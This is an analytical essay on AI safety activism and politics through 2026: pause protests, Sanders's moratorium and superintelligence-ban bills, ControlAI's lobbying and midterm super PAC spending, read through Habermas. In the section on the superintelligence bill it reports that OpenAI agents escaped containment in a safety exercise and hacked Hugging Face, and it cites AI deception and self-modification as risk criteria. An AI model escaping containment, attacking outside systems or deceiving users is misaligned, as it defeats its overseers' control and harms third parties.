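The poll by AIPI and Ball comes closest to passing Habermas's test of argument. It gave people reasons on both sides, and it came after months of public dispute, which Habermas later accepted could make a poll partly reflect public opinion. But it's unclear how many respondents had followed that dispute. Bold Decision found that 87% of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but they may not have heard the case for and against SB 1047. The 62% who supported the bill were probably expressing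 their values, in that they wanted somebody to make AI companies take precautions. They had not yet had much chance to argue about who that should be, or how much risk should remain.

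## Protests for a pause, from the 2023 open letter to the marches of 2026

Protesting takes more effort than answering a poll, and far fewer people have done it. Since 2023, some have spent days demanding that companies slow or stop developing more powerful AI, and a few have gone on hunger strike. Many of them want a pause, an idea made famous by a 2023 open letter from people in the field.

### From a letter to a movement

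In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, let them automate all jobs, or risk losing control of civilisation. They argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

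These are practical questions in Habermas's sense, and the signatories clearly thought that companies had no right to settle them. But their remedy was more technocratic. They asked the companies to pause voluntarily, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if that failed. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The signatories gave the public a good reason to object but no specific role, and the companies did not pause.

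Volunteers then took up the demand. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, founded PauseAI that spring to campaign for a global pause until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely. Its British branch started small. Joseph Miller, now its director, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he had turned up to a protest that Alistair Stewart had called outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. "There were just the two of us," he said. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, suggested on a podcast that crowds stayed small partly because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

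Stop AI, a group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and is willing to break the law. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's office, and police have arrested several of them. PauseAI, by contrast, forbids its members to do anything illegal. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the hunger strikes that a handful of activists tried in the Bay Area, Britain and India in 2025. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside DeepMind's London office, having been to a brief PauseAI protest that he thought was too easy for a company to ignore.

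Climate activists on hunger strike had mostly made demands of governments. Trazzi and the others addressed the companies, which makes sense because the companies decide what to train next. But Habermas justified civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority to reopen a question, and a chief executive who gives in to a hunger striker is still deciding without consulting the majority.

PauseAI and its allies later settled on asking each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if every other company and country did too, with independent auditors checking that nobody cheated. This demand was cleverer because a company loses nothing by making the promise alone, so its leaders can't reply that they would be handing the lead to a rival. PauseAI presents the promise as a first step towards binding international rules, but in the meantime the protesters are asking unelected tech leaders to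 decide whether to pause.

### Violence and the groups' answer to it

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat. Transformer reported that the threat had purportedly come from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned any form of violence.

Five months later, in the middle of the night on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years and had written about the existential risk from AI. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

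Anyone can post on a public chat server, so the messages don't make PauseAI responsible for what he allegedly did. It is harder to say whether telling people that AI may kill everyone will lead a few of them to think violence is justified. Transformer argues that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced many attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. This is plausible, though one comparison can't prove it. The groups know about the danger. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

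### The London march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. PauseAI held the next one with Pull the Plug, a group started at the end of 2025 by Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Pull the Plug campaigns against harm from existing AI products and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. In these assemblies, randomly chosen citizens hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

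The coalition changed how the organisers presented the march. PauseAI first advertised it as an "AI Safety March" with a single demand, the conditional promise from chief executives. It later renamed the march "March Against the Machines" and described it as a meeting of groups with different concerns, including testimonies from people AI had already affected and an assembly at the end.

Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates that the march from OpenAI's office past those of Meta, DeepMind and Google peaked at about 300 people. PauseAI (2026) claimed "more than 300" in its press release, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's recollection, describes marching with "thousands of other people", which is hard to believe because the organisers counted far fewer.

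The marchers' reasons varied widely. They often mentioned the environment, especially the water data centres use. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators feared that software trained on their work would replace them, and one of them had spent six hours sewing or painting a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple spoke about monopolies and hardly mentioned AI. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction. A musician called Andy suggested licensing AI so that people could use it only for legitimate purposes.

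Andy's suggestion answers the question of what people need AI for, which critics accuse AI safety of leaving out and which PauseAI hadn't asked. The marchers also weren't just repeating AI news. The headlines that week were about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the marchers Transformer asked about it hadn't been following it.

Some people who had come because they were worried about extinction were less pleased. One wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the day had felt mostly about disliking billionaire technology executives, whatever its stated purpose, and that they might not go to another PauseAI protest held jointly with a group they disliked. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, however, PauseAI's British branch called the march a great success at bringing together equal numbers of people from AI ethics and AI safety, two camps that had historically opposed each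 other.

The branch has also imagined its protests doubling in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. Starting from 300 marchers, the protests would reach a million in about late 2032. They would have only about 10,000 by early 2029, and a sceptical reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* pointed out that some forecasters expect AI to overtake top human experts by then.

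### September's warnings and the walkout to freeze AI

PauseAI got an unexpected boost from current and former employees of AI companies. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in alignment methods, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, wrote the same day that neither company was acting responsibly. A week later PauseAI's British branch protested at Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) presented the protest as taking the scientists' warning to the government. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Stories about AI agents hacking companies had appeared at the same time, so the sign-ups can't all be attributed to Hubinger's estimate.

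The estimate changed as people repeated it. Hubinger's "within the next decade" became "by the end of the decade" in Foot's report, which most readers would take to mean 2030. Miller told Foot that 10% was "somewhat optimistic" unless development paused. Protesters could not check any of these figures. Hubinger's figure is one well-informed person's judgement, so nobody could correct it the way fishers can correct an engineer who has forgotten a spawning ground.

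The most widespread protest was the "Freeze AI" walkout on 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. One of their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", which is nearly what the signatories of the 2023 letter had written. Students did much of the organising, and at one point 19 of the 22 planned sites listed on the organisers' website were universities or colleges. In Boston, students planned to call for a national freeze and "greater public oversight", according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

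PauseAI held another rally on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at around 1,000, more than three times the size of the February march. The estimate comes from a small AI news site and needs better confirmation. On 5 December Pull the Plug led a second March Against the Machines through London. Both Mills and Murden (2026), in the Socialist Worker report *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, put the turnout in the "hundreds". Giant heads of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were at the front of the march, although Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

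| Protest | Size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, DeepMind's London office, 2023 | 2 | Miller, in Foot |
| PauseAI, London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer |
| PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| Walkout to freeze AI, OpenAI's office, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen, at one of many sites | KQED |
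| PauseAI, 21 November 2026 | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| Pull the Plug, London, 5 December 2026 | Hundreds | Murden |

Attendance at the protests has not risen steadily. Stop the AI Race, the group behind Trazzi's San Francisco protest in March, drew only about two dozen people to a rally outside a technology conference there on 17 September, Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The rally came nine days after Hubinger's warning, in the city where people perhaps have the most to say about AI. The protests have brought AI onto the street, but the protesters are still very few compared with the majorities of Americans who say in opinion polls that AI is moving too fast.

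### Whose list of risks?

Irreplaceable, the non-profit that organised the October walkout, is a good test of what happens when other movements take up the experts' warning. Its founders, climate activists and leaders of civil-rights organisations and national unions, launched it in August 2026. It began with 18 partners and soon had 22, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), Women's March, Food & Water Watch and the consumer group Public Citizen. Only a few of the partners exist to campaign about AI. One is Evitable, which David Krueger founded. In 2020 Krueger and Andrew Critch listed politicisation among the things that could go wrong with discussion of existential risk.

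Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, introduces the danger of extinction with seven quotations. Five come from people who work or have worked at AI companies, including Hubinger, Coxon, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The other two come from US senators, including Bernie Sanders, who had just introduced a bill to pause advanced AI. Irreplaceable then writes, "The people building AI say it could kill us all," and adds, as its own claim, that these people are already stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities.

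Quoting chief executives makes sense even on a page that demands that they stop deciding the future, because a company's admission that its product is dangerous is better evidence than the same claim from an opponent, at least if the company has nothing to gain by it. Some critics think that AI companies do gain, because talk of world-ending power makes their products sound impressive. Irreplaceable also reminds readers that experts called the nuclear freeze of the 1980s naive. So it trusts experts about the size of the danger and wants the public to decide what to do about it. Chauncey Starr wanted the same division of labour for nuclear power.

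Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, also takes the nuclear freeze as a model, and the history supports part of the analogy. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people stayed away from campaigns against particular weapons because the arguments were technical. A freeze was easy to understand. Activists put it on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, where 59% voted for it, and later votes covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for it in New York.

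Forsberg was an expert, so the nuclear freeze shows that an expert's proposal can become a popular one. But a good part of the American public got to vote on the nuclear freeze, while nobody has yet voted on Irreplaceable's. Irreplaceable also goes too far in suggesting that after the New York rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments never agreed to Forsberg's freeze, and the later arms treaties had other causes too.

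Some of the risks that the public seems to have added to the experts' list were there at the start. The 2023 letter already mentioned jobs and propaganda, before the campaign narrowed to extinction. The real additions are data centres, water, copyright and surveillance. They have changed Irreplaceable's complaint more than its remedy, which is still the one you would choose to prevent extinction, a freeze on the development of more powerful AI. A freeze would slow the building of data centres, but existing systems could go on monitoring workers and imitating illustrators. Irreplaceable could answer that the freeze is meant to give the public and Congress time to write rules for everything else.

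Pull the Plug has gone further. Its form for joining the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, pressure on public services and damage to the environment, but not extinction. The group writes that women, racialised people and trans people feel the effects most. Marchers could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The group also calls for regulation and democratic oversight instead of a pause. Here people did rewrite the list, but by starting a different campaign rather than by persuading PauseAI to change its own.

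### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If so, a movement that warns of both would undermine itself. Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

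Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with opening passages about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

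The extinction stories raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. People considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the earlier one may well have been due to chance.

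These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and can direct it at only one thing. They are weaker evidence about politics, because reading five headlines once is very different from years of campaigning, and a legislature has limited time even if voters can worry about many things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined public and policy debate and found the distraction argument "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. That fits what happened in California, where SB 1047 did not seem to push out other AI bills.

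So extinction stories probably don't do the harm critics feared, but they may not do the good campaigners hoped for either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. This forces people to choose, whereas in an ordinary survey they can call everything important.

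Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about things unconnected to their own lives.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any of them would bring to a protest. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the subject of the winning message, but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. The messages were also short anonymous texts. When Hubinger said much the same thing in September 2026, with his employer's name attached, tens of thousands of people reportedly joined PauseAI. Signing up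 online is easy, but the response suggests that it matters who gives the warning.

### Should there be a movement at all?

Some people who want AI safety don't want a movement for it. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued against one in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, when the campaigns were just starting to grow. Leicht argues that people join a movement for a loose idea and a specific demand, and judge success by whether that demand is met, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, Leicht points out, its demand would already be unworkable.

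Leicht also thinks a movement for AI safety can't tell whether it is winning. Campaigners for safer roads could switch their focus from seat-belt laws to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Without such a measure, leaders will find it hard to keep members focused on the original purpose, and more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, will take over.

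Leicht's other argument is about credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposal to stop states from passing AI laws, partly, Leicht believes, because the public's opposition looked genuine. If wealthy AI safety funders pay to create a movement, opponents can dismiss the public's real worries as manufactured. Reckless protesters could also damage the experts' reputation. Leicht prefers narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047.

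Some of these predictions have come true. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes a march that was supposed to be about extinction but turned out to be about billionaires, and by December Pull the Plug's form did not mention extinction. But Leicht seems to have been too pessimistic about the demand, because campaigners dropped the GPT-4 threshold and kept the word "pause", which is vague enough to apply to several generations of models.

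Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of AI safety's "anti-politics". McCoy argued that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape what it does. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for AI safety video makers, objected that a small group of similar people had defined the problem so far. He asked how they could know what would benefit someone like him, who grew up in India. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, thinks many specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects. She has more sympathy for those who fear that public involvement will polarise the issue. PauseAI's American branch shares that fear. It tries to keep its message bipartisan and welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support its solutions.

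The dispute is partly about what counts as failure. Leicht asks whether a movement would help solve a problem that experts have identified, and by that test a movement that changes the subject has been captured. Habermas expected ordinary people to change an issue when they took it up from the "radical professionals" who first raised it. By that standard, illustrators who turn a march about extinction into one about their livelihoods are doing what citizens should. But if Hubinger is anywhere near right, the public still faces the danger even if it would rather talk about something else.

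### Who started it, and who can join

The protests do better than the bills and the polls when judged by their origin. The two men who protested outside an office in 2023 had no official power, and they built a following in public instead of hiring one. Pull the Plug also seems to have come from outside the AI safety field. Its *Let People Control AI* describes the founders as "a small group of ordinary people", which is slightly too modest, because Lurken had already helped to start one of Britain's best-known protest groups. People without technical knowledge brought the complaints about copyright, water and work, though the alarm about extinction came from experts.

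Irreplaceable is harder to classify because its founders came from established organisations with members, staff and political experience, so it looks partly like the kind of actor that uses an existing public. Habermas would have accepted an old organisation taking up a new issue if its members could debate its position. Whether Irreplaceable meets this condition depends on whether nurses, for example, could discuss a freeze before National Nurses United endorsed one.

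Anyone can join a march, unlike SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, but some people are much more likely to come. Transformer described the San Francisco crowd in March as mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that few outsiders would have understood. The London coalition did better, ending its February march by asking people to discuss their fears in small groups and disagree respectfully.

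Openness also means being honest about aims. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking to people about jobs and children to build support for measures against AI's risks in general, including catastrophe. Sherman, who is mainly worried about extinction, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". There is nothing wrong with this if campaigners are open about their final aim, as Sherman is. But if a group recruited parents by talking about chatbots and then told Congress that those parents wanted a halt to superintelligence, it would be using them much as Adenauer's party used pensioners. Hiding donors raises the same problem, as Leicht saw, because it gives opponents a reason to ignore everybody in the movement.

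Pull the Plug invited the December marchers to a "people's assembly" afterwards to discuss the results of what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. Everyone at the people's assembly had chosen to come, probably after marching against AI companies, whereas a citizens' assembly chosen by lot would include people who like AI and people who have never thought about it, and it might decide against a pause. Campaigners who demand binding citizens' assemblies are therefore offering to give up control over the decision, which no other demand in these protests requires.

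## Bills, lobbying and election money in 2026

Few AI safety advocates have offered to let a randomly chosen assembly decide. In 2026 most worked through ordinary politics, so they needed legislators to introduce bills and donors to pay for advertising. In the United States the legislator was often Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, who wrote two bills to pause parts of AI development.

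### The Data Center Moratorium Act

In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed a bill to stop construction of AI data centres, where companies train and run their models. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up".

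American bills often open with findings, the facts meant to justify the law. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) lists sixteen, all about what company heads, AI scientists or the signatories of open letters have said or done. Ten are about the dangers of AI. For example, Jim Farley of Ford expects AI to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade, and Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The other six are calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 letter.

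Sanders quotes these people as authorities, but he also gives the net worth of five of them, from $101 billion for Bill Gates to $826.6 billion for Elon Musk, so the findings also list what very rich men have admitted they plan to do. He mentions warehouse workers only as the 600,000 or more people Amazon reportedly plans to replace with robots, and he quotes nobody who lives near a data centre.

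The rest of the bill would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and ensuring that workers share in the gains. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. They would have to require these centres to create union jobs and give affected communities the power to approve or reject them.

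Few of these conditions follow from expert warnings about extinction. More than 100 communities had already imposed their own moratoriums by March, according to Sanders's office, and 12 states were considering them. Residents and local officials acted first and two members of Congress followed, which is roughly what Habermas meant by outside initiative. The origin of a clause is hard to prove, but those on electricity bills and union wages look more like corrections from the public than anything in California's SB 1047 does.

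The bill would only keep the moratorium in place until a later law gave communities a veto. Even then, a community could block a data centre but not a model. If one county turned down a data centre because of the noise, the company could train the same model in another county that wanted the jobs, and federal reviewers would decide whether the model was safe to release.

Parts of the bill go further than its title suggests. It covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks of computers that use very large amounts of power, which might include a large supercomputer for weather forecasting. It would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would at first apply to almost every country, including American allies.

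The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a page on the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, listed no further action by June.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his second bill on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI.

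The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The leading models of 2026 arguably did that already, so the ban might have covered products in everyday use. The bill's text requires a system to beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

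The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that they would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means being dissolved.

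| | Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced AI, for a time |
| What ends the pause | Congress passes laws that meet the conditions and expressly end it | The new department is staffed and has set its rules |
| Who decides afterwards | Federal reviewers on AI products; communities on data centres | The department, advised by a board of AI experts |
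| State in early December 2026 | Not passed | Not passed |

The second row of the table matters most for the charge of technocracy. The March bill would require elected representatives to vote before construction could start again, while the September bill would let officials end the pause by finishing their work.

Congress would still make the largest decision itself, because a permanent ban is a judgement that people should not build something, however useful it might be. Whether to build it is a practical question in Habermas's sense, and alignment research leaves that question out. But specialists would strongly influence what the ban meant. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. If testers found that a model lied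 to its users in 2 out of 1,000 trials, and that counted as a capacity to deceive, the ban would cover much of the industry. If it didn't count, somebody would have to decide what rate of lying did.

Sen. Bernie Sanders said in his office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". But according to the summary, only experts would sit on the advisory board. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments on their rules, but they don't have to follow those comments.

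### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, Swante Scholz, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He said he was not speaking for his employer.

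AI safety advocates disagreed about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) opposed the bill as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that a ban would give up medical and economic benefits because of mostly speculative dangers, and that China would carry on anyway. His point about speculative dangers was weaker in September 2026 than it would have been a year earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise that summer and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that a leading company can lose control of its systems,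 though not that AI will destroy humanity.

The objection about China is stronger, because the American pause would start immediately and an international agreement might take years. Sanders and Casar want the government to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime. How much the objection matters depends on whether the country that builds superintelligence first could control it. President Trump assumes it could, since he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If Sanders is right that nobody could control it, the winner would be in as much danger as everyone else.

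The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Around the beginning of December, Sanders gave a speech in the Senate calling AI a national emergency and urging his colleagues to pass both the pause and the ban. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he told Congress to start listening to the American people and, a little later, to "start listening to experts". The public and experts mostly agree for now in wanting more caution on AI, so Sanders hasn't had to choose between them.

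Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders can introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could still veto anything they pass.

### Persuading legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has worked more quietly in Britain. Its staff seek meetings with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, brief them on the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a short public statement. The signatories agree that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. In 2024 the government had promised legislation on the most powerful models,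 but it had still not introduced it.

These meetings meet Habermas's test of argument better than a poll does. A sceptical MP can ask why anyone thinks an AI system would resist being switched off, and ControlAI's adviser has to answer. But the adviser also chooses what to present, and nobody in the room argues the other side. Constituents aren't there either, and in that respect the campaign resembles the inside access that Habermas thought was the usual way onto the political agenda. ControlAI does publish the signatories' names, so voters can at least ask their MP why she signed.

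An MP risks very little by signing. If the government later tells its MPs to vote against a strict AI law, one who signed after an interesting meeting may well vote as told. An MP who has received 500 letters on the subject has a reason to rebel, whether or not she finds the argument convincing. ControlAI seems to recognise this, because it also offers an online form that people can use to write to their representatives.

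In one week of September, Sanders tried both to put public pressure on legislators and to persuade them directly. He spoke at a conference on AI legislation that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also attended, and he brought in experts to brief his fellow senators.

### What each side spent on the midterms

Unlike lobbying, election money can help replace a legislator instead of persuading one. Much of it goes through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). "Dark money" groups also spend on elections but don't disclose who funds them.

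The main industry group was Leading the Future. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. The group ran one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and later one in favour of data centres. The industry's super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

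Public First and its allies backed candidates who wanted stronger AI laws. The AI company Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. The president of Anthropic's main rival was funding a campaign against regulation. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending to political divisions within the industry.

It is therefore hard to say how much "the industry" spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to super PACs and dark money groups from AI companies, executives and investors, including both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gage counts only what super PACs spent on supporting or opposing candidates, a total of $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that favoured the industry spent $27.9 million of this, while safety groups and groups Gage calls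 "AI populists" spent $44.4 million, about 60% more.

Gage's figures come from FEC records collected and sorted by Transformer, an ally of the safety groups whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. But anyone can look up the records, and the figures do little to support the safety groups' presentation of themselves as underdogs.

Leading the Future was struggling before the election and reported no new donations in the third quarter. In late October, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them.

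### Results in a landslide

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the industry groups lost the general-election race they had backed most heavily, in South Carolina, and most of the other Republicans they backed also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Gage reports that all 11 candidates opposed by two of the populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost.

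These records look better than they are because the election was, by some measures, the Democrats' best result since Watergate. Republicans whom an AI company supported or a safety group opposed would often have lost anyway. A fairer test would be whether these candidates did worse than similar candidates in races where nobody spent money on AI.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In the NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. This seems to contradict Hashim, but a lifelong Democrat may truthfully say that AI was a major factor and still have voted as she always does. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% may include people who are angry about their electricity bills but have no opinion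 about superintelligence.

The local votes on data centres were much clearer. Gage counts 40 of 41 measures in 10 states that went against the industry, and Giella later counted 46 of 47. People were voting on something that would affect them directly, and they acted mostly without the safety movement and for their own reasons. Hashim notes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States, so these voters may have slowed AI development more than any pause campaign has.

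The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before. If he is right, the election will have greatly affected AI policy even though few people voted with that in mind. Habermas would recognize this situation, in which voters choose a party for other reasons and leave it to decide what to do about AI.

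### The charge of manufactured support

Opponents of AI safety advocacy sometimes call it astroturfing, meaning a donors' campaign made to look like a grassroots movement.

Professional safety advocacy depends on a few large fortunes, mostly from technology. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who helped create Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is among ControlAI's backers. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic, so a law that suited the company could make them money. Their investments would be an unlikely reason to want Anthropic banned, though, and Tallinn has also supported calls for a pause.

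Donors at least influence which worries have organisations campaigning about them. Someone who fears extinction from AI can find a paid campaigning job much more easily than an illustrator worried about copyright can. Donors have made the fear of extinction more prominent than it would otherwise have been, even if they didn't invent it.

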